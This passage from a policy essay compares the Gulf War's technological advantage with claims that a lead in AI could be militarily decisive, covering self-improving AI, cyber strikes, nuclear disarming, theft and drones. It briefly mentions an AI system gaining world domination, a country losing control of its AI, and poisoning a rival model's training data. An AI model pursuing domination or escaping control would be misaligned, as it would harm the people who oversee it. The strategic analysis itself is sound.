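Daryl Press argued that either better technology or better skill would have been enough on its own. Lightly equipped Marines defeated an Iraqi attack at Burqan, in Kuwait, which he took as evidence that skill could win without advanced equipment. He thought better Iraqi soldiers could not have stopped the M1 tanks at Wadi al Batin because the tanks were so well protected.

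Biddle replied that the Marines at Burqan were mainly defending, which is usually easier than attacking prepared positions. At Wadi al Batin, at least 76 Iraqi tanks scored no more than 11 hits at point-blank range but still destroyed four M1s, so better gunners would surely have done more damage. Biddle is more convincing about casualties, but Press was asking what made the victory so one-sided.

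Thomas Keaney, who had worked on the Survey, gave more credit to air power. Mahnken and Watts (1997), in *What the Gulf War Can (and Cannot) Tell Us about the Future*, emphasised "situation awareness", meaning how well each side understood what was happening around it. This explanation is the closest to a computing lead, because sensors, navigation and communications all contribute to situation awareness. Biddle objected that they had not explained how to measure it. He also noted that the Coalition won at Burqan and Khafji after Iraqi forces surprised it, and that Iraqi troops had shown similar weaknesses against Iran, when they faced little threat from the air.

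Press (2001) later argued in *The Myth of Air Power in the Persian Gulf War* that air power was "neither sufficient nor necessary" for the victory. He gave much of the credit to the training and equipment of American and British ground troops. Like Biddle, he gave ground forces a larger role than they have in the popular account of the war.

None of this makes the computing lead decisive in the strict sense. Biddle notes that people had expected the Coalition to win, and were surprised only by how few soldiers it lost. He also suspects that the Iraqis would have done about as badly with American equipment if they had used it with no more skill. If so, the Coalition needed advanced equipment to win with so few losses, but it may not have needed better equipment than Iraq had.

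### A revolution in military affairs?

Many analysts saw the Gulf War as the start of a "revolution in military affairs", in which long-range precision weapons and control of information would replace large tank battles. *War in the Information Age* (Mahnken, 1996) predicted that computing would transform the tools and conduct of war over the next few decades. American commanders had their own reasons to favor this view, and the Wilson Quarterly's *A Less than Splendid Little War* describes how they presented the Gulf War as a model for the future.

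Cohen was more careful, and thought the technology could bring fundamental change only if armed forces also changed their organisation and methods. The Project on Defense Alternatives quotes his conclusion in the Survey that "if a revolution is to occur, someone must make it". Rochlin and Demchak cite critics who said that after the first few days of air combat, the fighting was more like a structured training exercise than an ordinary war.

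Biddle thought technology was widening the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but changing little between equally skilled ones. He therefore warned against cutting training to pay for new weapons. The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018) also argues that human skill will matter more as armies adopt artificial intelligence. But Biddle accepted that future weapons might still cause a revolution, since evidence from 1991 could not rule it out.

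### Why Iraq was easier to beat

North Vietnam had years to learn how the sensors and bombers worked, while Iraq had only six weeks. Iraqi tank crews adapted mainly by leaving their tanks, which protected them from aircraft but backfired by exposing the army to a ground attack. In Laos, by contrast, the United States had no large ground force to exploit North Vietnam's reactions to the bombing.

The Coalition also had a more limited task, since it could stop once it had driven Iraq's army out of Kuwait. McNamara's barrier was meant to make North Vietnam give up its effort in the south, and whether that happened depended on how much loss its leaders would accept. Counting destroyed trucks could not show how close they were to giving up. North Vietnam also had powerful allies to replace its losses, whereas the Soviet Union cooperated with the Coalition against Iraq, according to War on the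 Rocks.

North Vietnamese troops were good at concealment, which Biddle's simulations suggest is one of the best defences against long-range sensors. They also had jungle to hide in, so skill was not the only reason they did better than the Iraqis. The Iraqi army had to defend open desert, although scenario A suggests that even there a much more skilled force could have inflicted very heavy losses on the attackers.

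After 1991, other countries and armed groups studied the Gulf War to find American weaknesses. The United States again defeated Iraq's army quickly in 2003, but it then spent years fighting insurgents who hid among civilians and attacked its vehicles with roadside bombs.

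## Whether a lead in AI would be decisive, 2014–2026

Some researchers, company executives and officials expect artificial intelligence to give one country a far greater advantage than the United States had over Iraq in 1991. The usual term for this, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which defines it as a lead in technology and other resources big enough for its holder to achieve "complete world domination". Bostrom worried that the holder might be an AI system, but most later writers have a government in mind.

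Bostrom's standard for a decisive advantage is much higher than the one by which codebreaking was decisive at Midway, where the Americans also needed carriers, good pilots and some luck. The advantage has to be enough on its own, and against everyone, and none of the wartime computing leads came close to that.

The standard also rises over time. According to the EA Forum's reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and domination may be much harder than destruction. From 1945 to 1949, for example, only the United States had atomic bombs, but it did not force the Soviet Union out of eastern Europe or stop it from blockading West Berlin and building its own bomb. This was partly because American leaders chose not to attack and partly because they had few bombs at first.

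### How the claim spread

The claim that a lead in AI would be decisive is usually about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most intellectual work, or superintelligence, which would far surpass them. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain "irreversible dominance". In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, warned that the United States was not prepared for Chinese competition in AI.

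Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggested in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the Coalition's military advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War. The comparison is weaker, though, if Biddle is right that the Coalition's technology worked so well partly because of Iraqi mistakes.

Schmidt returned to the subject with the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and the technology executive Alexandr Wang. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe two levels of advantage that an AI-designed "superweapon" might give:

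- **Subnuclear dominance.** A country could defeat its rivals in most kinds of conflict but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. The examples include a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure.
- **Strategic monopoly.** A country could also prevent nuclear retaliation, which would leave its rivals "subject to its will". It might do this by locating every missile submarine and mobile launcher, or by shooting down every missile.

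*Superintelligence Strategy* compares a country that alone has superintelligence to the Spanish conquistadors facing the Aztecs. But the Spanish also had thousands of local allies and were helped by a smallpox epidemic, so the effect of their technology is as hard to isolate as the effect of Ultra.

Jim Mitre of RAND, an American research organisation, was more cautious in his 2025 testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*. He said AGI "might" lead to the sudden appearance of a "wonder weapon", and listed this as one of five problems to plan for. He did not estimate how likely it was.

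The claim has since reached official policy. The Trump administration's July 2025 plan, "Winning the AI Race", promised overwhelming economic and military benefits to whichever country came to dominate AI. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) objects that the United States and China are not heading for a single finish line. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, replied that Amodei had mostly asserted this rather than shown it, and asked how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. Supporters of the claim have proposed four main ways this could happen.

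### AI that speeds up its own development

Two Bletchley codebreakers were among the first to suggest that machines might improve themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues quote Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that thinking machines "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing and helped write the 1945 report on Tunny, later described an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design ever better machines.

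Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI system that does research at 100 times human speed, so that ten thousand copies would be equivalent to a million researchers if nothing else slowed them down. They assume that other things would, and consider what would happen if AI development became only ten times faster overall, which would still fit a decade's progress into a year.

This could make a short lead much more valuable. Suppose one country reaches the tenfold speed-up four months before its rival. By the time the rival reaches it, the leader has made progress that would have taken 40 months at the old pace. If both then continue at the new speed, the rival stays that far behind, although it reaches each point only four months after the leader.

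For this to produce a decisive advantage, several things would have to be true:

- **Researchers are the bottleneck.** If progress depends mainly on having enough chips to run experiments, a million extra researchers would help much less.
- **The speed-up lasts.** The easiest improvements may come first, so each later one could take more work.
- **The rival cannot copy the results.** Stealing one finished system could wipe out the whole lead.
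- **The leader stays in control.** Hendrycks and colleagues think that a country that rushed this process would probably lose control of its AI, in which case it would not have won anything.

Experts disagree about how soon superintelligence could arrive. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* reports that many leaders of AI companies think it could arrive in three to five years if current trends hold, but stresses that other researchers are more sceptical. Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) reported in November that some experts thought it might arrive as early as 2027. An early date would not by itself make the lead decisive, because a country that gained 40 months' worth of progress in software would not also gain 40 months' worth of new ships and missiles.

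### Cyber operations

Mitre asked the senators to imagine an AI company announcing a model that could do the work of a million top programmers "at the touch of a button". A country with such a model might find so many weaknesses in an enemy's computers that it could keep the enemy from striking back in cyberspace. He called this a "splendid first cyber strike", after the nuclear strategists' term for an attack that destroys all of an enemy's weapons.

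The attacker would have to break into nearly every important system before the defender repaired it, and most of the break-ins would have to work on the first try. Power and water systems are probably the easiest targets. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the software in these systems can go years or even decades without repairs, because the operators can't shut it down or the manufacturer no longer exists.

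Military systems should be harder to disable, as the political scientist James Fearon discusses in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Countries already keep much of their nuclear command systems off outside networks, and he thinks they could do so more rigorously. They could also protect radio links with printed tables of random codes. The effects of an attack on communications would probably wear off, so the attacker would have to follow it quickly with bombs or an invasion.

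The defender can also use AI to find and repair its own weaknesses. If both sides have similar systems, Fearon thinks AI might even make war slightly less likely, because neither side could be sure its weapons would work. He accepts that if the gap were large, a country that could protect its own systems while disabling the enemy's would have a great advantage in conventional war, at least for a while. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the related danger that a country might enter a crisis without knowing that an enemy had already broken into its systems.

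The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models' hacking skills, partly by having them attack simulated networks. A model that succeeds could probably break into a real network with a similar design and defences. The same result is much weaker evidence that the model could carry out a splendid first strike, which would have to succeed against many unfamiliar systems at once, some of them not connected to the internet.

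### Disarming a nuclear power

A nuclear-armed country deters attack mainly through its second-strike capability, the ability to do terrible damage in return with the weapons that survive a surprise attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) treats this capability as the main obstacle to a decisive strategic advantage. A country seeking that advantage would have to reduce the harm it expects from retaliation to a level it could accept.

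AI might help an attacker find hidden weapons by combining satellite pictures, sonar and intercepted signals. In June 2026 AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* set out what else the attacker would need to do at the same time. It would have to prevent the enemy from responding to the first sensor warning by launching its missiles. It would also have to track every missile submarine and destroy them all within minutes, since each can carry many warheads. China and Russia also have mobile launchers, which can leave their bases during a crisis.

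*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a simple formula for when such an attack would be worthwhile. Let π be the chance of destroying all the enemy's weapons, *D* the damage from retaliation if the attack fails, and *I* the cost of attacking. The attacker breaks even if the gain from success is

*V* = [*I* + (1 − π) × *D*] ÷ π.

The chance of complete success falls quickly as the number of targets grows. Suppose there are 100 targets and each attack succeeds or fails independently. If retaliation would cost the attacker 100 units and the attack itself costs one, the results are:

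| Chance of destroying each target | Chance of destroying all 100 | Gain needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 176 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 12 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 2 |

An attacker with a 99 per cent chance of finding and hitting each target would still suffer retaliation nearly two times in three. At 99.99 per cent the attack looks almost safe, so a big enough improvement could undermine deterrence.

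Fearon's best argument is that no leader could know which row of the table applied. Nobody can rehearse an attack on another country's whole nuclear force, and a simulation's accuracy depends on its assumptions. The chances would not be independent, either. If AI made it possible to see through the oceans, all the submarines would become vulnerable together, but a hidden flaw in the method could make the attacker miss them all.

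The defender could also build decoys, move its weapons at random or keep more bombers in the air. Fearon passes on a suggestion that Russia could put missile submarines in Lake Baikal and the United States could put them in Lake Superior, where enemy submarine hunters couldn't reach them. Even a perfect missile defence might not protect a country, because an enemy could smuggle small nuclear weapons into its cities in advance.

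These measures take time, however, and Fearon admits that AI could improve the odds of a first strike if the other side's forces stayed the same. The danger would therefore be greatest if the lead appeared suddenly and the target had a small nuclear force. Even so, he argues persuasively that a disarming strike would remain an enormous gamble. He also shows that an attacker can gain little without one. The United States has been unable to make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons, even though North Korea has a tiny economy and the United States has thousands more warheads.

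*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* contrasts the nuclear standoff with a race to AGI, in which the winner gains "absolute domination" and the loser has no second strike. The model assumes this, so it shows how countries might behave if they believed the claim but provides no evidence that the claim is true.

### Faster weapons research

Hendrycks and colleagues call superintelligence a way to "fast-track all future military innovation". *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) explains one way this could work. Trying ten thousand solutions to a difficult scientific problem has usually been far too expensive, so governments have relied on a few excellent teams. If AI makes attempts cheap enough, trying many solutions can be worthwhile even when each attempt is much less likely to succeed than one by a good human team.

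If each attempt has one chance in a thousand of success, 5,000 independent attempts give a 99 per cent chance of at least one success. Someone still has to pick out the good design from thousands of bad ones. A computer can quickly check many kinds of software, but engineers have to build and test a new missile or submarine detector, and 5,000 prototypes would be expensive.

After that, a country has to produce the weapon and learn to use it. Fearon gives the example of an AGI system that produces a brilliant design for drone swarms. The country would still need factories and trained units, and people in different organisations would have to agree on thousands of small decisions. Similarly, punched-card machines at Los Alamos sped up the implosion calculations, but the bomb also needed plutonium from huge reactors that took years to plan and build.

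Fearon concludes that the most important military effect of AGI may be on a country's defence industry. This would still be a large advantage, but it looks more like the American lead in shipbuilding during the Second World War than a sudden wonder weapon. Robots might eventually shorten the delay between a design and a working weapon.

### How long leads last

Recent estimates put the American lead over China in AI models at several months, and they differ partly because they compare different things. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put open models, which anyone can download, about four months behind the best models. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* puts open Chinese models three to six months behind the best American ones, and attributes a broader estimate of about seven months to Epoch. Another Cipher Brief article, *America's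 AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, says the lead has shrunk from more than a year to two or three months, though it is an opinion piece arguing against current American policy.

These figures cover only models that outsiders can examine. Carlos Perez, a security specialist, told The Cipher Brief that China also has unreleased models. American companies can keep their best models private too, so the true gap could be smaller or larger.

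The same article goes too far in calling a lead of a few months "effectively meaningless" for war on the grounds that armed forces take years to absorb new technology. If both countries needed three years to put a new model into service, the leader would still have it a few months earlier. But a four-month lead disappears if the rival's armed forces need only two and a half years. Differences in how quickly countries adopt AI could easily be larger than the present differences between their models.

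### Invention and adoption

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gain most from a major technology by spreading it through the economy. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in important areas of chemistry, but the United States rose faster because it had many more engineers who could apply new machinery across its industries. On this view, a country could invent the best AI and still fall behind one that used AI more widely.

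Mitre made a similar point about armed forces. He cited research by Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, which suggests that the ability to adopt a new technology matters more than being first to invent it. British commanders' failure to use the decrypts from Norway and France in 1940 supports this.

China may be well placed if adoption matters most. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers were concentrating on efficient models, wide adoption and the use of AI in physical machines. He attributes this partly to Chinese companies having less access to advanced chips. According to The Cipher Brief, China accounted for 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024.

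Ding's historical cases developed over decades, so they don't rule out an AI system that changes the balance of power within a year. But they give reason to doubt that having the best model in a given month would matter much. For such a lead to matter much, the AI system would have to do much of the work of adoption itself, by designing factories, running them and reorganising the military forces that use their products. Some researchers expect superintelligence to do this, but it would be much harder than designing a weapon.

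### Copying, theft and sabotage

A rival that can steal the leader's results doesn't have to match its research. A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run it. Hendrycks and colleagues think that a single unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging program, would be enough to spy on most AI companies. By contrast, if a German spy had photographed Colossus, Germany would still have had to build its own and find people who knew how to use it.

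Rivals could also try to stop the leader. Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to start with spying and hidden sabotage, such as corrupting a model's training data. Rivals could then move to overt cyberattacks on power and cooling systems, and finally to missile strikes on data centres. Burying a data centre for protection could make construction take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars. Hendrycks and colleagues are among those who take a strategic monopoly most seriously, but for these reasons they think an attempt to get one would probably fail. They call the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction".

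This standoff depends on rivals noticing the danger in time. If the final advance came from better software running in ordinary data centres, they might not know what to attack until it was too late. Germany never tried to destroy Bletchley's machines because it did not know what the machines were used for, so secrecy could protect an AI project as much as fortified buildings would. Rivals might also hold back from bombing a nuclear-armed country.

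The claim could cause a war even if it is false, because a government that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack while it still had one. *Demonstrating Restraint* considers foreign governments that fear the United States would use a decisive advantage to threaten their survival. Karl Mueller, who contributed to the same collection as Fearon, thinks leaders' beliefs about AI will affect stability more than its actual capabilities will.

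### Guided drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has tested a much more modest use of AI. Both sides rely on small explosive drones that a pilot steers by live video. Both also use jamming to drown out the radio link between pilot and drone, often just before the drone reaches its target.

A drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour that loses its link 300 metres from a truck needs another 18 seconds to get there. A truck moving at 30 kilometres an hour travels 150 metres in that time, so a drone that flies straight ahead will miss. Engineers therefore added small computers that can follow a target in the camera's picture. The pilot chooses the truck and the software then steers the drone for the last stretch, much as the SCR-584 radar followed an aircraft after an operator had selected it.

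This made jamming less effective, but troops have other defences. They put nets over roads and cages around vehicles, which work whether a person or a computer is steering the drone. They also use smoke, camouflage and decoys to confuse the cameras. Some drones avoid jamming with little need for AI by trailing a thin fibre-optic cable that carries the video and the pilot's commands. Russia was quick to use these drones in large numbers.

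Russia has also been developing its own AI guidance. In April 2026, the fifth year of the war, Frenkel, Mozur and Satarian reported in *US, China race to build AI weapons* that, according to American officials, Russia was building Lancet drones able to circle and choose targets by themselves. Both sides can get similar cameras and chips, so neither has kept the technology to itself for long.

Fearon thinks that adopting drones early helped Ukraine hold back Russian advances and helped Azerbaijan conquer the disputed region of Nagorno-Karabakh. Both cases are evidence for the value of drones in general, most of which have depended on human pilots. AI guidance has probably improved the chance of a hit under jamming, but it has not visibly decided a campaign. Fearon also expects better targeting to favour defenders, since attackers have to leave cover to take ground.

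In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to attack bombers at several airfields. Fearon mentions the attack as an example of how a country can get weapons past an enemy's defences. But it also supports the other side of the nuclear argument, because the drones damaged or destroyed bombers that could carry nuclear weapons. Russia could still retaliate with its missiles and submarines.

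These drones show how quickly an enemy can respond when it can observe a new weapon in use every day and examine the wreckage. They run small programs for a narrow job, so they aren't evidence of what AGI would do.

### Comparing AI with wartime codebreaking

Writers on AI and war usually compare AI to the atomic bomb, although Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions how well the comparison fits. Codebreaking is a better match in one important way, because much of what AI produces, like a decrypt, helps only if someone acts on it, whereas a bomb destroys its target directly.

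Cyber operations require similar secrecy. A country that attacks through an unknown flaw in a computer system may reveal the flaw, and the enemy can then repair it, just as Germany could change a cipher. The attacker might therefore hold back for the same reason the Admiralty limited its use of Ultra against U-boats. But the whole AI effort would be much harder to hide than Bletchley was. Companies advertise their models, employees change jobs, and Hendrycks and colleagues note that satellites can easily detect large data centres.

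The comparison is weakest on generality, because the wartime machines were special-purpose. The bombe could not break Tunny, and the guns that stopped the V-1 were useless against the V-2. A general AI system might start work on such a new problem at once, so an AI lead may last longer than the history of those machines suggests. The system would still need information to work with, as Bletchley needed cribs.

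Bletchley's lead also reinforced itself, because the messages it read supplied cribs for finding later keys. Germany interrupted this process by introducing a fourth Enigma wheel and a new codebook. AI that improves AI could build a lead much faster, since the bombes played no part in designing their successors, but it could also depend on electricity, advanced chips or something else that a rival can cut off.

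The clearest difference from the Second World War is that AI models are commercially available. Germany could not buy a bombe or a Colossus, and it still had nothing like them when it surrendered. Today a government can rent many of the best models or download slightly older ones for free, and its engineers can learn from published research. A lasting lead would probably have to come from unreleased models, which outsiders know the least about.
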